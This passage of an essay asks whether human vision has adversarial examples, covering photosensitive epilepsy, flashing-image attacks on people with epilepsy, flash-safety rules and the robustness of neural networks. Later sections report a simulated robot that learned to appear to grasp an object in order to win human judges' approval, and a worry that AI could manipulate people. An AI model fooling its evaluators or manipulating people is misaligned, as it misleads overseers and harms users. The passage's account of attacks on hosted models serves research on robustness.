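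But this link doesn't show that gamma oscillations cause seizures. *Do cortical gamma oscillations promote or suppress perception?* points out that they might instead help prevent a seizure when the brain encounters a dangerous stimulus.

A recent experiment also complicates the simple account of synchrony. Benedetto, Steinwurzel and colleagues (2026), in *Altered cortical synchronization in photosensitive idiopathic generalized epilepsy*, compared 15 photosensitive patients with 21 healthy people. They used many three-second bursts of flashes and measured how consistently each person's brain kept time with them. For n bursts, the measure is

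$$\text{ITPC} = \left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{i\varphi_j}\right|$$

where φ_j is the point that the brain's response has reached in its cycle at a given moment of burst j. The result is 1 if the timing is identical in every burst and close to 0 if it is random. The patients' responses were stronger than those of the healthy people but less consistent in their timing.

This measure compares bursts, not individual neurons, so it doesn't rule out neurons firing in sync during a seizure. The researchers also discarded bursts that contained epileptic activity. Twelve of the 15 patients were taking epilepsy medication, which may have affected the timing of their neural activity.

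### The Pokémon broadcast

In December 1997, a prime-time episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in Japan showed rapid flashes of red and blue. Jordan and Vanderheiden report that 685 children went to hospital, and that more people sought medical help after news programmes showed the clip later that evening. An official report found that over 10 per cent of viewers had symptoms, including headache and dizziness.

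The figure of 685 is for hospital visits, not seizures, and the symptoms ranged from nausea and hyperventilation to convulsions, according to *New study follows up on 'Pokemon' seizures* (Associated Press, 2004). *Photic and pattern induced seizures* (Harding, Erba and colleagues, 2005) reports that only 24 per cent of those who had a seizure during the cartoon had had one before. Okumura and co-workers later surveyed doctors who had treated 103 of the patients and found that the children had generally not had another seizure unless they already had epilepsy. Many of these children therefore had a susceptibility that years of everyday visual experience had not revealed.

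Live Science's *Cartoon Seizures* argues that the episode was largely mass sociogenic illness, in which symptoms spread through a group without a physical cause, because headache, dizziness and vomiting are not typical of seizures and photosensitive epilepsy is too rare to explain so many cases. This is plausible for many of the viewers with milder symptoms, and news coverage may have added to their number. It is less convincing for the hospital visits. At a rate of 1 in 4,000, an audience of 2.7 million would include nearly 700 people with photosensitive epilepsy, and the abnormal EEG response is far more common in children than the epilepsy itself.

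### Flashing images sent on purpose

Some people have used flashing images as weapons. In 2008, attackers posted flashing animations on online forums run by the Epilepsy Foundation, a US charity. In 2016, someone used Twitter to send a flashing image and a threatening message to Kurt Eichenwald, a journalist with epilepsy, who then had a seizure. Attackers also used Twitter to target followers of the Epilepsy Foundation in 2019 and of the UK's Epilepsy Society in 2020. Looking away is not a reliable defence, since Jordan and Vanderheiden calculate that a viewer may see nine frames of a fast video before she can react.

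One attack in the UK interrupted a fundraising campaign by Zach, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy. Zach was unharmed, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures after engaging with the campaign online, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Campaigning against such attacks led to "Zach's law", section 183 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023*, which came into force on 31 January 2024. The Next Web (2024) described the offence as a world first.

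The law makes it a crime to send or show someone flashing images intending to harm a person with epilepsy. Harm includes alarm and distress as well as seizures, and the crime can be committed even if nobody has a seizure. The sender need not have a particular victim in mind if it was reasonably foreseeable that someone with epilepsy would see the images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. An internet service does not count as the sender of a message that someone else sent through it.

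### Keeping dangerous flashes off screens

Most dangerous flashes reach viewers by accident, and safety rules aim to prevent this. Jordan and Vanderheiden compare the five main sets of rules, which cover British television, Japanese television, broadcasting worldwide, images on screens in general, and the web. The strictest web rule bans anything that flashes more than three times a second. Other rules also depend on the brightness, colour and area of the flashes, and the British and Japanese broadcasting rules limit striped patterns too.

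These rules can't protect everyone. Binnie and co-workers modelled the British rules of 2001 and estimated that material that follows them would still affect 0.1 per cent of the people who react to the most provocative flicker. Their model assumed that flash rate, brightness and area contribute to the danger independently, which experiments have barely tested. Fisher and colleagues cite a more cautious prediction that such rules protect at least two thirds of people with pattern-sensitive seizures.

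Enforcement seems to help. A Japanese study suggested that fewer people had a first seizure while watching television after the rules came in. The UK regulator Ofcom found 30 broadcasts that broke its rules between 2005 and 2021, and viewers made 80 per cent of the complaints that started those cases. A promotional film for the London Olympics drew 30 complaints in 2007, although *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* notes that the reports of seizures were not medically verified.

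Since 2001, broadcasters have been able to check programmes with commercial software. Before that, checking one minute of suspect video frame by frame could take a person 30 to 60 minutes. Online platforms have a harder task because anyone can upload a video. TikTok screens uploads automatically and lets users skip the ones it flags. Apple's devices have had a setting that dims flashing lights in videos since 2023.

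It is hard to tell how well such measures work. Barbu, Banda and Katz trained a network to find dangerous flashing and soften it, but they used videos to which they had added the flashes themselves. They had untrained observers rate the videos and did not compare the results with the safety rules. Screening software that Apple and the games company Electronic Arts released in 2023 does not strictly follow any international standard. Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri write in *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (2026) that good prospective data on screens and seizure risk in children are still lacking.

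Video screening also can't prevent seizures caused by flashing objects. *Red-light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had seizures triggered by a flashing pen popular with children.

### Disrupting a system and steering it

A picture that triggers a seizure is more like an input that crashes a computer than one that fools a classifier. For example, a small compressed file can expand until it fills a computer's memory, and the program then stops giving answers at all, rather than giving a wrong answer the sender chose. Similarly, a flashing picture of bananas can trigger a seizure without making the viewer mistake the bananas for something else.

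The networks that are easiest to fool can't have a runaway response to an image, because that requires feedback. ResNet-50, for example, passes signals in one direction only and does the same number of calculations for every image. Yet a tiny change to an image can make it give the wrong label, because an attacker can steer any system whose answer depends on the input in a way they can exploit. A system can have either weakness without the other, so the fact that flashes can disrupt some brains is not evidence that small changes can steer them.

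Flashes are also large changes by the standards of adversarial attacks. Under the main web rule, a flash counts only if its light and dark states differ by at least a tenth of the screen's maximum brightness. In a grey picture, that means changing each pixel value by about 0.05 if the picture is bright and about 0.35 if it is black, which is about 5 and 35 times the change the crocodile conjecture allows. The flashes also repeat over a large area in plain view.

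Flashing also works whatever the picture shows, whereas the changes used to attack a network usually have to match the photograph. That is why Elsayed's team could use the same changes turned upside down as a control. Flashing doesn't have to be designed for one person's brain either. The people who attacked Eichenwald and the epilepsy charities only had to know that he and the charities' followers had epilepsy.

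Doctors discovered photosensitivity without gradients. Gowers described seizures set off by bright lights in 1881, and a report from 1953 describes a boy who had them when he looked at striped curtains or his father's tie. The danger depends largely on a few properties, such as flash rate, brightness and area, which doctors can vary one at a time. An EEG also gives them better feedback than a button press, because it can show an abnormal response without a full seizure. Technicians stop the flashes if a seizure seems to be building. *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof-of-principle trials* reports that doctors can evoke these responses repeatedly and reproducibly, which makes them useful for testing new drugs.

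This history gives the access view limited support. Simple searches found a weakness that depends on a few coarse properties of an image, but would have missed one that depended on the exact combination of 150,528 pixel values. That explains how such a weakness could have escaped notice, but does not show that it exists.

Hibbard, Allen and colleagues (2026) report in *A Cerebral Basis for Visual Discomfort and Visual Stress* that troublesome patterns can also cause discomfort and illusions of colour, shape and motion in people who never have seizures. This is the closest these images come to controlling what someone sees. But a person who sees colours shimmering among stripes still knows that she is looking at stripes, and the pattern's designer can't make her see a chosen object, such as a crocodile, instead.

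### Why evolution left the weakness in place

The flicker and patterns that provoke seizures are rare in nature, so they probably did little harm before people built striped escalators and television sets. Hibbard and colleagues suggest that the weakness may also be a side effect of how the visual system saves energy. It uses only a few active neurons to represent an ordinary scene, which works because natural scenes share certain regularities. An image without them can produce an excessive response. One such regularity is that contrast falls in a typical way from coarse detail to fine. How far an image departs from this typical decline predicts nearly half the variation in how uncomfortable people find photographs, paintings and random noise.

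Some triggers do occur in nature. Fisher and colleagues mention photosensitive baboons that jerk and fall out of trees when sunlight flashes off rippling leaves. Evolution can leave even a harmful weakness in place if it affects few animals or comes with a useful trait.

Photosensitive epilepsy weakens the argument that natural selection would have removed any adversarial examples from human vision. Optimised changes to pixels are rarer in nature than flickering sunlight, so natural selection didn't directly favour resistance to them. That resistance could still have arisen as a side effect of selection for vision that works in fog, in shade and at the edge of sight.

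## What does human vision prove about what machines can achieve?

Long before computers could recognise objects well, researchers had a good reason to think they eventually would, because brains already could. Elsayed and colleagues apply the same reasoning to robustness. If researchers knew conclusively that human brains could resist a certain class of adversarial examples, they write, "this would provide an existence proof for a similar mechanism in machine learning security". The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

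1. People classify photographs accurately.
2. Nobody knows of a change as small as those that defeat standard networks that makes people fail.
3. People classify photographs with their brains, which are physical systems.
4. If one physical system can do something, engineers could in principle build another that does it too.
5. So engineers could build a machine that classifies photographs accurately and that no such change can fool.

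The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. If nobody knows of a small change that fools people, we can infer only that engineers could build a machine with no known weaknesses. To conclude that a machine could have no such weaknesses at all, we have to assume the absence view. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this mistake by qualifying their claim with "if we knew conclusively". They also suggest that if brains can be fooled, researchers should perhaps concentrate on systems that stay secure even though some of their parts are easy to fool.

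Others rely on the argument with fewer conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* suggests that defences for networks might be based on the biological mechanisms that protect people under normal viewing conditions. Guo and colleagues describe, and then question, a general belief that imitating primate neural representations will make artificial vision robust.

### Is human vision stable enough for the argument?

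People sometimes play down networks' weaknesses by pointing out that humans fall for visual illusions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) replies that creating an illusion takes skill and effort, whereas a single step along the gradient is often enough to fool a network. This is true, but illusion designers have never had a gradient to follow. Both the absence view and the access view predict that fooling people will take more effort, so the difference doesn't help us choose between them.

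The same paper argues that human vision evolved to work reliably without deadly mistakes, but natural selection had no optimised attacks to select against.

*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) argues that human vision can't be stable. It imagines a person in a room who labels images on a monitor by choosing from a list. She is an image classifier, so mathematical limits on all image classifiers also apply to her. But these limits concern all possible images, nearly all of which look like static. Like the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues, they don't show that small changes would make her misread photographs.

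The paper also concludes that a machine meant to see as people do should not resist every small change, because people don't. This is useful even if we can learn little about photographs from the proof. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay from 2024, similarly describes a robust classifier as one whose answer changes only when a person's would. Human vision is therefore a standard for when a machine's answer should change, as well as for how often it should stay the same.

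The evidence for the premise about accuracy is also incomplete, because people would have to be both accurate and stable on the same task, and nobody has measured both.

The answer also depends on whether the system that resists attack is the whole person or only the brain's way of turning an image into an answer. A person has eyes that move, neurons that respond variably, a memory of earlier pictures and a skull that keeps attackers from reaching the brain. If these provide the protection, engineers could still build a machine as hard to attack as a person, but they would have to give it similar protections. A computer model that reproduced only the brain's way of turning an image into an answer might be as easy to fool as ResNet-50.

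### What should engineers copy?

Even a sound existence proof doesn't show how to build anything. Kriegeskorte points out that engineering solutions often don't follow biological ones closely, as with planes, trains and cars. Engineers who want to copy the brain's robustness have to guess which part of the brain produces it.

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested one candidate, the wiring, using a version of flyvis, the model of fly vision that Dhawan also attacked. The input was a simulated approaching object, and a decoder predicted whether the object would hit or miss. The attacker could repaint the object's surface, and a 3D rendering program kept the paint consistent as the object moved and grew.

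The fly model coped well with noise, flicker and fog, but failed when the attacker optimised the paint. Two comparison networks that treated time in the same way but lacked the fly's detailed wiring were more robust under almost every kind of disturbance. The fly's wiring did seem to reduce computation, because it has few connections. The fly model needed about 150,000 times less computation than the most demanding network tested, but one of the comparison networks had the same number of connections and needed just as little.

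These results don't settle what wiring contributes, because the researchers tested one trained copy of each network, and the equally sparse network had 1.5 million trained values, compared with the fly model's 734. Still, the results don't support the hope that an engineer could get robustness by copying a wiring diagram.

The attacks also led to a weakness that real animals have. If the light and dark parts of a moving pattern swap between one moment and the next, flies, monkeys and people see it move the wrong way. Researchers call this the reverse-phi illusion. The model's predicted probability of a hit fell sharply at each swap. Garcia-Duran and colleagues suspected that the illusion and the optimised paint both disrupted a simple signal of motion:

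$$g(\tau) = \big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t) - C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle$$

Here C_i(t) is the brightness at point i at time t, compared with the average over the whole view. Point j is the neighbour of i farther from the centre, τ is a short delay, and the brackets denote an average over time and all such pairs. As an object approaches, its image expands, so light or dark patches reach i before j and g is positive. A negative g means the image is shrinking.

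The team then chose paint to minimize g at a delay of 80 milliseconds, without using the network. The predicted probability of a hit fell to about 0.3. When they maximized g instead, the probability stayed above 0.8.

Secrecy therefore offers little protection when a weakness comes from a widely shared and well understood mechanism. An attacker who knows how flies in general detect motion may not need to know anything about a particular fly. But the attacker in this experiment could repaint the whole object, so we can't infer from the result whether animals are vulnerable to small changes. The team also did not show the paint to real flies.

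Engineers could also copy the brain's activity. *Limited but consistent gains in adversarial robustness by co-training object recognition models* (2024) reports small improvements from training networks on human EEG recordings as well as on photographs. Guo and colleagues doubt that copying IT cortex would add anything to adversarial training, because units in robust networks are already slightly less sensitive to small changes than the sites they recorded in a monkey.

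This is a good reason not to expect much from copying single neurons, but a weaker reason to give up on copying the brain, because perception as a whole may be more robust than the neurons it depends on. If so, engineers would have to copy how the brain combines neurons' responses.

Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback and sideways connections in the brain may protect it from adversarial attacks. Garcia-Duran's team found limited support for a similar idea in a network that estimates motion by repeatedly refining its answer. Increasing the rounds of refinement from one to six, and from six to twelve, made the network more robust to one attack that used its gradients. Against another attack, twelve rounds were better than six, but six were no better than one. When the team gave similar networks the coarse input of a fly's eye, extra rounds had little or no consistent effect.

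### If people really are robust

On the view that human brains lack adversarial examples, robust perception is a realistic goal for machines, and networks' remaining weaknesses come from how engineers build and train them. Better learning should then bring networks closer to human robustness, even against an attacker who knows every weight.

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes a 2018 disagreement between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both write about AI alignment. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", inputs that look ordinary but produce the wrong answer. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network than classifying most pictures correctly, and that adversarial training would probably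 work given enough capacity and data.

The essay leans toward Christiano's side, partly because Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks also change what people report seeing. If an image altered to make a robust network answer "dog" also looks like a dog to us, the network has learned something close to our category of dog. Progress since 2018 also fits Christiano's guess. ViT-g/14, a very large network trained on a lot of data, is both more accurate and more robust than its predecessors, though it still gets 29 per cent of photographs wrong under attack.

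Higher robustness scores may also fail to make networks agree more with people. Among the 17 additional robust networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, neither size nor accuracy, with or without an attack, reliably predicted agreement with people. The networks agreed with one another 67.2 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as they agreed with people. These were all among the most robust networks available, so a wider range might show a trend. Still, engineers who want human-like robustness should compare their networks with people directly. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying networks that learn what each category looks like as well as how to tell categories apart.

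### If people are only hard to attack

On the access view, human vision doesn't show that robust perception is possible, because nobody has subjected a person to the attacks that defeat networks. Garcia-Duran and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits this view, which is that networks become robust to the disturbances they trained on but stay vulnerable to those designed against their architecture. If the same is true of brains, evolution and experience would have protected us against fog and shade but not against changes optimised to fool us. Applying this explanation to human vision is a large extrapolation from a few networks, and the team doesn't do so.

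An engineer who accepts the access view would try to give a machine the protections people have. This is easiest with a hosted model, which users can reach only through its owner's computers. Once the weights are public, attackers can run the model privately, and most of these protections disappear.

| What may protect a person | Could a hosted model have it? | If the weights become public |
|---|---|---|
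| Nobody can read her parameters | Yes | Lost |
| She answers few questions | Partly, through limits that attackers can evade with many accounts | Lost |
| Her answers vary | Yes, by adding noise | Attackers can average over the noise |
| She remembers earlier pictures | Partly, by comparing new images with old ones | Lost during private testing |
| Her brain differs from other brains | Yes, if the owner trains many versions | Lost for every version released |
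| She can look again from elsewhere | Yes, if the model controls a camera | Kept, but attackers can plan for many views |

Keeping a network's weights secret helps but is not enough to protect it. Reznik and colleagues found their images with a search that needs only the probabilities a network gives to each category, not its gradients. Each run tried at most 11,000 images, a small number for a hosted service with many users. An owner can make this search harder by returning only a label, but hard-label attacks such as Sign-OPT need only that label.

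The largest difference between people and deployed models may be that models come in identical copies. An image that fools one copy of a network fools all of them, unless the owner has added randomness, while an image built to fool one person might not work on anyone else. An attacker can also test thousands of images on a private copy and use only the one that works against the target copy.

Owners could make their copies less alike. Suppose an owner trains K versions of a model and deploys them equally. If an attack computed on one version has a probability t of fooling any other, it fools a share

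$$\frac{1}{K} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big)\,t$$

of all copies. In Dhawan's test, an attack on one version of the fly model worked on another 15 per cent of the time. With ten versions that unlike, an attack on one would fool 23.5 per cent of copies instead of all of them. But Elsayed and colleagues computed each attack on ten networks at once, and it fooled networks outside that group 57 to 89 per cent of the time. At those rates, ten versions would reduce the damage only to between 61 and 90 per cent of copies. Those attacks used a large budget, and smaller changes would probably transfer less well.

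According to Kriegeskorte, an attack on one network will often fool another that started from different random weights but was trained on the same pictures. The attack is much less effective if the training pictures also differ, though it may still cause some extra errors. Every person has a different visual history, so people may be better protected in this way than networks trained on the same pictures. Giving each network its own training data would be expensive.

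Making versions of a model robust may also make them more alike. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that attacks computed on robust models transfer reliably to other robust models, under both L2 and L-infinity limits. Owners who combine adversarial training with the use of several versions may therefore gain less protection than the two methods' separate benefits would suggest.

### Will more capable systems be harder to fool?

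*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that machines may not become robust as they become more capable, even though people are both capable and apparently robust. Its main evidence comes from KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than people do. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, using less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. This opponent won 97 per cent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. It still won 76 per cent when KataGo searched 10 million positions, although about 2,000 are enough to make it strongly superhuman.

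The Go program KataGo outperforms people in ordinary games but still has weaknesses that a dedicated search can find. This is a reason not to infer a network's robustness from its accuracy on photographs. It is weaker evidence about whether robust vision is possible, because Go has no equivalent of a perturbation budget and the opponent won by steering whole games into unusual positions.

The essay gives rough odds of 20 per cent that adversarial robustness will be solved before AI transforms the world, 45 per cent that it will be solved afterwards and 35 per cent that it never will be. It counts the problem as solved if nobody could in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. A vision system could meet that standard and still misclassify some altered images, so these odds are not a forecast about image classifiers.

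The essay's pessimism about images looks somewhat dated. It cites a leading defence that correctly classified 74 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs and 43 per cent under attack with a budget of 4/255. A year later, ViT-g/14 scored about 10 points higher on unaltered photographs and about 28 points higher under attack, although the attacks in the two tests may not have been equally strong.

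The paper takes the access view seriously. It suggests that people may have adversarial examples too, which are just harder to find because human experiments are expensive and the brain is a black box. It also warns against relying on secrecy, since researchers have attacked many systems without seeing inside them. Instead, it suggests, a system might detect an attack in progress and learn to resist it. A person can do something similar when she notices that a picture has tricked her. But an attacker could also exploit the system's ability to learn by teaching it something harmful.

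*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* compares the problem to cryptography, in which attackers and defenders were evenly matched for decades before defenders pulled ahead. A good cipher stays secure even when everyone knows how it works, as long as a short key remains secret, which suggests a standard for robust vision. Users can replace a leaked key at once, but an owner whose model's weights leak may have to train a new model.

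The essay also mentions a machine that learned to fool human eyes. People judged whether a simulated robot had grasped an object, and training rewarded the robot for their approval. It learned to appear to grasp the object without doing so. It learned this without access to anyone's brain, but the trick relied on what the judges could see and didn't require a hidden flaw in their vision. Engineers who train machines on human judgements have to guard against such tricks whichever view is right.

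### Could machines use such weaknesses against people?

In a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) raises a related worry that AI will allow targeted manipulation of people, and that this manipulation will become more powerful as AI improves. He thinks he "wouldn't stand a chance" against a system that could generate video, sound and text for his particular brain, based on his online history. He regards adversarial examples as a sign that such precise control of a neural system may be possible.

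His evidence is the bias of 2 to 3 percentage points that Veerabadran and colleagues found with their smallest changes. Even a bias this small could matter in a large population. If a million people each faced an evenly balanced choice, a two-point shift would change about 20,000 decisions.

This is weak evidence for the kind of control Sohl-Dickstein fears. The experimenters didn't tailor the pictures to individual viewers, and the task gave people almost nothing else to base their choice on. A history of clicks and purchases would reveal much more about what holds someone's attention than about how their visual system responds to individual pixels. People can be manipulated with plainly visible material, so his broader worry could be justified even if human brains lack adversarial examples.

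Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look less trustworthy. Experimenters could test this by computing two slightly altered versions of a portrait and asking people which face they trust more. A bias toward one version would extend the findings on cats and trucks to first impressions. To show an effect on votes, they would have to give each voter only one version, along with the candidate's party and policies, and see whether votes still differed between the versions.

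Claims about language or moral judgement also need separate evidence. One reader of *Ironing Out the Squiggles* worries that human values may have adversarial examples, partly because attacks on robust networks can change what people see. But if someone reports a dog in an altered photograph of a cat, we learn little about how they would judge an unfamiliar moral case. Limits on pixel changes also have no obvious equivalent for arguments, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

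Stability may not be desirable outside perception. Another reader points out that a tiny change to a business plan can make the difference between profit and failure. A good judge should therefore sometimes change her answer after a tiny edit, whereas someone identifying a banana almost never should.
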